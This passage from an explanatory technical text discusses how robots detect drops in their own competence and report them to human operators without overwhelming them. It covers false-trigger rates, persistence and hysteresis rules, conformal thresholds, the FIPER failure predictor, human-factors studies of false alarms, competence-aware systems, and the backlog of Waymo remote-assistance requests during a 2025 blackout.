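A robot can tell the operator that something unexpected has happened as soon as the trigger fires, and send the new forecast when it is ready, so the operator can look at the video while the simulations run. In the example with the box, the operator could take control after 9 seconds instead of 55. The Jackal's display also gave early information. It showed the current model quality assessment next to the forecast, so an attentive operator could have seen the assessment drop before the reassessment finished.

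An early warning is sent before the robot has determined whether a surprise matters, and operators may stop responding to warnings that are usually wrong. A designer could limit early warnings to cases where a second quick check also indicates a problem, for example when the robot has stopped moving or its estimated arrival time is later than the deadline.

#### Stopping while the robot reassesses

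A robot that keeps driving during a reassessment may get into worse trouble. Its forecast also goes out of date, because in 46 seconds at 0.5 m per second it travels 23 m from where the simulations began. Stopping avoids both problems. If stopping isn't practical, the robot can start the simulations from where it expects to be when they finish, although this relies on the same world model that has just made a bad prediction.

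Stopping uses time that the robot may need. A robot with 10 seconds to spare will miss its deadline if it stops for 46 seconds, even if the surprise turns out to be harmless. If only one trigger in 50 follows a real change in competence, the robot stops for a total of about 38 minutes for each real change it finds. Stopping makes most sense when continuing could damage the robot or hurt someone, or when the deadline is far away.

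The robot also needs a fallback in case nobody responds. The designer can work backward from the last moment when the fallback is still safe. Suppose a hovering drone has three minutes of battery left when its competence drops, and needs one minute to land. It must start landing within 120 seconds. If the trigger takes 4 seconds and the reassessment takes 46, an operator who hears only the final forecast has 70 seconds to respond. An operator who is warned as soon as the trigger fires has 116 seconds.

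## Keeping false and trivial reports from overwhelming operators

A robot that checks its predictions every second can trigger far more often than a person can respond. Even with a correct world model, a surprise threshold of 0.05 on one variable produces false triggers on 5% of checks, or 180 times an hour. Checking three independent variables at the same threshold raises this to about 513 times an hour.

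If a robot with one monitored variable reported every trigger and the operator spent five seconds on each report, the reports would take up 15 minutes of every hour. Ten such robots would need two and a half hours of attention per hour. Filters can reduce this time a lot, but they also delay some true reports and block others.

### What changes the number of false triggers

Correlations between variables make little difference. With three variables, the robot triggers 180 times an hour if they always fall below the threshold at the same moments, and 540 times if they always do so at different moments.

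Correlations over time matter more. If errors tend to last ten seconds, 5% of checks are still below the threshold, but the low values come in runs of about ten. The robot then has around 18 separate episodes an hour and can report each episode once.

The predicted spread has the largest effect. A threshold of 0.05 corresponds to an error of 1.96 predicted standard deviations. If the predicted spread is twice the real one, ordinary errors almost never reach that limit. If it is half the real one, they reach it about a third of the time.

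| Predicted spread | One variable, per hour | Three variables, per hour | Ten robots with three variables, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the real spread | 1,180 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Correct | 180 | 513 | 5,130 |
| Twice the real spread | 0.3 | 1 | 10 |

Doubling the predicted spread reduces false triggers, but the robot then has to be twice as far off course before a real problem is detected.

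Slow reassessments also limit the number of triggers. A robot with one monitored variable that stops for 46 seconds after each trigger, as in the earlier example, can reassess only about 55 times an hour. Ten such robots would still send about 550 reports an hour, which is one every six or seven seconds.

### Persistence rules

A persistence rule requires several low checks in a row before the trigger fires. The table assumes one check per second, a threshold of 0.05 and independent errors between checks. The last two columns show the average wait after a real change in one variable.

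| Low checks in a row | False triggers per hour, one variable | False triggers per hour, three variables | Wait after a shift of 4 standard deviations | Wait after a shift of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 513 | 1 s | 6 s |
| 2 | 8.6 | 64 | 2 s | 40 s |
| 3 | 0.4 | 9 | 3 s | 244 s |

Requiring three low checks removes more than 99% of the false triggers on one variable and delays detection of a large, lasting change by only two seconds. For a small change, however, the delay grows from six seconds to about four minutes, because most checks after such a change still look normal. A CUSUM test with a similar false-trigger rate would detect the small change in about 15 seconds.

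The rule works less well if errors last for several seconds. A gust that pushes a drone off its line for ten seconds produces ten low checks, so requiring three doesn't filter it out. The rule can also miss a real event that ends within a second or two, such as a brief loss of grip, unless it has a lasting effect on a monitored variable.

### Reporting only when the outcome changes

A designer can also filter the reports without changing the trigger. The algorithm by Conlon and colleagues reports after every reassessment, even if the forecast hasn't changed. Reporting only when the label changes, for example from "good" to "fair", seems an obvious improvement. It also removes trivial reports, such as one that a robot with a minute to spare will arrive two seconds later than expected.

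With only ten rollouts, though, the label often changes by chance. In the earlier example, where 60% of rollouts meet the deadline, two reassessments of an unchanged robot produce different labels about 66% of the time, so this rule blocks only about a third of the unnecessary reports.

Using separate thresholds for lowering and restoring confidence helps much more. Suppose the robot reports a loss of competence when its score falls below 0.4, and reports a recovery only when the score rises above 0.75. Scores between these values change nothing. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. For the unchanged robot, with 55 reassessments an hour, the rules compare as follows:

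| When the robot reports | Unnecessary reports per hour |
|---|---|
| After every reassessment | 55 |
| When the label changes | 36 |
| When the score crosses 0.6 in either direction | 25 |
| Below 0.4 for a loss, above 0.75 for a recovery | 4.5 |

The wide gap delays reports of moderate changes. If the true share of successful rollouts drops from 60% to 40%, a single threshold of 0.6 detects the drop after 1.2 reassessments on average, and the pair of thresholds detects it after 2.6. At 46 seconds per reassessment, detection takes about two minutes instead of one. If the robot meets a wall and every rollout fails, it reports the loss after one reassessment under either rule.

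A robot may send no report when its score falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and stays there, even though its prospects are clearly worse. The display could still show the current score to operators who choose to look, and interrupt them only for reports.

### Thresholds that vary over a run

Conformal prediction uses past runs to set an alarm threshold, without assuming how warning scores are distributed. Suppose a designer records the highest warning score from each of a robot's 19 successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 19 old scores therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to 5% for the whole run.

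The number of past runs limits how strict the bound can be. A 1% bound needs at least 99 successful runs. With ten runs, the best possible bound is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

A constant threshold has to be high enough for the noisiest stage of the task. If a robot arm's score normally reaches 8 during a grasp but only 2 on the way to the object, a threshold of 10 would not flag a score of 6 on the way, although that is three times the normal value. A threshold that varies over the run can be low during the approach and higher during the grasp.

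A conformal band limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run. The designer computes the average score at each step, then makes the band around it wide enough that the required share of past runs stays inside from start to finish. If the designer instead set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores at each step, every step would have its own 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one would be about 92%.

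#### FIPER's two warnings

FIPER, a failure predictor by Römer and colleagues, predicts failure only when it detects both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. It measures unfamiliarity with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first network's output on observations from successful runs. Their outputs nearly match on familiar observations but usually differ on new ones.

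FIPER computes its other score by sampling many possible plans and measuring their entropy, which is high when the plans are scattered. Unlike the distance between plans, entropy stays fairly low when the robot has two good options, as long as the plans for each option are tightly clustered.

Each score has its own thresholds, set using only successful runs, so nobody has to make a robot fail on purpose. If the designer chooses a 5% limit on false alarms, a new successful run under the same conditions as the calibration runs is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of triggering one during the whole run. Requiring both warnings before raising an alarm preserves this limit, because the combined alarm can't occur more often than either warning alone.

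The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures or ensure that most alarms are correct. Suppose 950 of 1,000 runs succeed and 5% of those, about 48, trigger a false alarm. If the detector catches 36 of the 50 failures, fewer than half of its alarms are correct.

The bound also stops holding when conditions change, such as the lighting, the objects or the policy itself. Robots reassess their competence during a task because such changes happen, so operators most need the bound in the conditions where it is least dependable. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful runs to train the unfamiliarity score and set its threshold, although the proof strictly requires separate runs.

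#### What the tests found

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, using 50 successful runs per simulated task and ten per real task. They compared three kinds of threshold and averaged the results over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%. Detection time is the share of the maximum run length that had passed when FIPER correctly flagged a failure.

| Threshold | Covered by the guarantee | Failures detected | Successful runs without an alarm | Detection time |
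|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | Yes | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Separate percentile at each step | No | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |

The headline results come from the version in the last row, which the guarantee doesn't cover. It had a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for the best earlier method, but it raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. At that rate, an operator with ten robots, each making 20 successful runs an hour, would get about 70 false alarms an hour.

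Even the two guaranteed versions raised false alarms in 13% to 16% of successful runs, more than any of the limits. The tests included successful runs with altered objects and starting positions, so this doesn't contradict the proof, but it gives a realistic idea of how far the false-alarm rate can rise when conditions change. There were also too few calibration runs to meet the strictest limits.

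The results support requiring both warnings. When either warning alone could trigger an alarm, the version with separate percentiles raised one in 95% of successful runs. Requiring both slows detection, however. The combination had a detection time of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for action uncertainty alone and 0.18 for unfamiliarity alone. In a task with a 60-second limit, the difference would be 3 to 7 seconds.

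The short window over which FIPER adds up its scores works like a persistence rule. Römer and colleagues found that using only the current step's score flagged most successful runs as failures while detecting real ones only slightly earlier. Adding up scores over the entire run detected failures very late, mainly because failed runs last longer and so collect higher totals.

The researchers chose the window length and threshold type based on how well they worked across all five tasks. They did the same for the earlier methods, so the comparison is fair. However, a team with a new task would probably get somewhat worse results.

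### Ignoring perceptions that flicker

Some false triggers come from software that interprets images. A vision-language model may alternate between reporting that a robot is holding a book and that it isn't, even though nothing has moved. A robot that replanned after every contradiction might never finish its task.

Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, describe a monitor that reacts only to persistent contradictions. The robot keeps a probability for each fact that matters to its task. After every image, it multiplies each fact's odds by the odds a model assigns to it from that image. If the model can't determine from the image whether a fact is true, the odds stay the same.

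Suppose the robot is 90% sure that it is holding the book, and its plan requires it to be at least 75% sure. If the model gives only a 30% probability for the next image, the robot's belief falls to 79% and the plan continues. If the image after that gives 80%, the belief rises to 94%. If that image instead gives 30% again, the belief drops to 62% and the robot makes a new plan.

The same arithmetic makes the monitor slow to react after a long run of consistent images. If a robot starts at even odds and sees ten images that each give 80%, it needs 16 contradictory images at 30% before its belief falls below 75%. CUSUM avoids this because its total can't go below zero. The update also counts every image as new evidence. If a radio behind the gripper looks like a book held in it, more pictures from the same angle will make the robot more certain of the mistake.

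In simulated household tasks, the complete system succeeded in 86.7% of simple tasks, 57.1% of medium ones and 66.7% of hard ones. A version that treated the model's answers as facts succeeded in 40.0%, 21.4% and 0%. The complete system also called its planner about two times per task, while the other version called it four to ten times. But the complete system also makes plans that work for several possible situations, which would reduce replanning by itself. Azran and colleagues did not test the monitor separately, so its contribution is unknown.

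The monitor triggers replanning rather than a report to an operator. A designer could use the same running odds to decide when to report, and reports would then have the same delay after a long period without trouble.

### How people respond to false alarms

Designers often make alarms oversensitive because they assume a false alarm does less harm than a missed problem. Research on operators gives reasons to doubt this assumption. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means continuing other work while the alarm is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and missed problems to reduce only reliance.

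Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a target centered while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds, and a failure occurred in half of them. The students worked in four groups:

- One group had no alarm.
- One had a perfect alarm.
- One had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials.
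- One had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

Both imperfect alarms were therefore wrong on 32 trials, but false alarms slowed students' responses much more than missed failures did. Students took an average of 0.42 seconds to respond to a failure with the perfect alarm, 0.82 seconds with no alarm, 0.88 seconds with the alarm that missed failures, and 1.91 seconds with the alarm that gave false alarms. The false-alarm group was also worse than the group with no alarm at telling failures from normal trials.

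False alarms reduced reliance too. For the group with false alarms, silence always meant that the gauge was normal, so the students could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. They still tracked the target less accurately during silent trials than the group with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Missed failures had no measurable effect on how quickly people responded when an alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may come to distrust the whole system. The extra sounds may also have distracted them.

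Each group had about eight students, so the exact times are uncertain, but the direction of the effect is worrying for robot operators. In the false-alarm group, 56% of the alarms were true, compared with only about 2% of triggers in the earlier example where competence changed at one check in 1,000.

#### Air traffic controllers

Experienced operators don't always stop responding to alerts when many are false. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. The alerts came from five control centers, and 47% were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones, and they responded no later. Aircraft at those centers also didn't lose their required separation more often.

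This is probably because the controllers didn't depend on the alerts. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert sounded, because they were already watching the aircraft on radar. An operator watching one robot on live video is in a similar position, but one who looks after ten robots, or does other work between reports, has to depend much more on the reports. Comparing five centers could also miss a modest effect, since the centers may differ in other ways.

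The rates elsewhere are often higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts at centers that handle aircraft en route. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a West African control system issued over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. At about one alert a day, interruptions were few, but controllers had almost no reason to believe an alert.

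Fewer false alarms may not be enough to make people use a warning. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes a driving experiment in which participants ignored the warning sounds whether their reliability was high or low.

### Warnings with several levels

A graded alarm shows how likely a problem is, whereas an alarm with only one level gives the same signal for a faint suspicion and a near certainty. Labels from "very bad" to "very good" grade a robot's self-confidence in a similar way.

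In 2014, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarms with two, three and four levels in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students did arithmetic while an automatic system inspected 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container and could not check it themselves. All three systems were equally good at detecting faults, and each produced 68 alerts.

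| System | Alert level | Share that were true | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four levels | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The students ignored almost half the alerts with the two-level system and had no good way to choose which ones to ignore. When the alerts were graded, they acted on every red one and became more selective about the rest. They made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four.

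All of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The students missed about as many faulty containers as before, because the three-level system's 52 yellow alerts included about 15 real faults and people ignored most of them. Grading the reports may not help if the main danger is missing a real loss of competence.

The students with four levels treated yellow almost like green, so in practice they used the system as a two-level alarm with a higher threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested whether the extra levels were useful in a study of 60 students, adding a two-level alarm that sounded only for the stronger signals, so that 69% of its alerts were true. Students and alarm together missed the fewest faults with this system, even though the alarm itself missed more than the others did. Apparently the students took its alerts seriously enough to make up for the faults it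 missed.

Grading alerts doesn't always help. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no advantage of three alert levels over two. For robot reports, a sensible starting point would be to interrupt the operator only for reports that pass a fairly strict threshold, and to show the rest in a quieter display. A designer would still have to test this with robot operators, who can often look at a video feed before they decide.

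### Learning when to ask for help

A fixed threshold doesn't account for what the operator would do with a report. Competence-aware systems learn this from the operator's reactions. In *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (Basich, 2020), the robot can work at several levels of autonomy, and the operator may approve an action, disapprove it, override it or give no feedback. The robot estimates how likely each reaction is in each situation, then chooses the action and level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost.

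Suppose a request for approval takes 2 units of the operator's time, and an override takes 10. The robot should ask whenever the chance of an override is above 20%. If it initially assumes a 50% chance at a certain kind of crossing, it asks every time at first. After 20 crossings with one objection, a simple estimate is 2/22, or about 9%, so the robot stops asking there. It keeps asking wherever the operator still objects often.

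Unlike most work on self-assessment, Basich defines competence as the best level of autonomy for each situation and action, given full knowledge of how the human would react. Competence therefore depends on legal limits and the operator's trust as well as the robot's ability. A robot might be able to cross a road and still have low competence in this sense if its operator always wants to approve the crossing.

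Basich and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about learning, such a system eventually settles on the right level whatever its first estimate. In a self-driving car experiment, this took about 30 runs and 50 pieces of feedback, while the expected cost fell from about 25 to about 10. They also tried an early version on a real self-driving car.

What the robot has learned can go out of date. If a wheel wears out after 20 approved crossings, the robot will still tend to cross without asking because of those approvals. Basich suggests that after a change to the system, the robot should return to a more cautious level in every situation the change affects. A robot that reassesses its competence during a task could do the same after a trigger.

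The feedback can also expose a gap in the robot's model. If an operator's approvals and rejections of an action seem random to the robot, the operator may be using information the robot lacks, such as whether children are nearby. Learning is harder for a fleet, because different operators may react differently to the same request.

In VLAConf's simulated tests, helping 10% of the runs improved results as much as helping all of them. An operator's time is therefore best saved for the few runs that need help, as long as the robot can identify them.

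### Grouping reports that have the same cause

A robot often sends several reports about one problem. It can send the first immediately, then hold the others for a minute and combine them. The operator may then learn up to a minute late that the problem has got worse, so the robot should still report serious losses immediately.

Reports with a shared cause are a bigger problem when one person or team supervises many robots. Ten robots each sending one report an hour produce one every six minutes on average, which an operator can easily handle. But if a wet floor or a power cut affects all ten, the reports arrive within the same minute. A monthly average would hardly show such a peak.

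On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo operates robotaxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Responses slowed, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

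Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that traffic lights began to fail around noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

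Because of the delays, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's report on a city hearing in March 2026. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The authority also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 in the area.

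Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They answer requests and don't watch the cars continuously. Messages take at most about a quarter of a second each way, so the connection was probably not the bottleneck.

Such a team can quickly fall behind. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 workers could answer 8,400 an hour, but 800 cars each asking once every five minutes would send 9,600. After one hour, 1,200 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take almost nine minutes to reach a worker, even if no other city needed help. The rates in this example are invented because the real ones aren't public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered a Senate inquiry without disclosing how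 often their remote workers step in.

Each request made sense for a single car that was unsure about an intersection, but together the cars sent the same question hundreds of times. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. This is a form of grouping, in which one human judgment about the region replaces many about single intersections. Waymo gave no figures for how much this reduces the load.

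According to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so remote workers may have had to free certain cars first. A system that handles each car's request separately can't easily work out the right order.

Grouping reports can hide an unrelated fault. During a power cut, a car with a faulty camera may stop at a dark signal among dozens of working cars. If the system attributes every stop in the region to the power cut, nobody will look at that car. A robot should therefore keep running its own check and send a separate report if it is still stuck after the operator has dealt with the shared cause.
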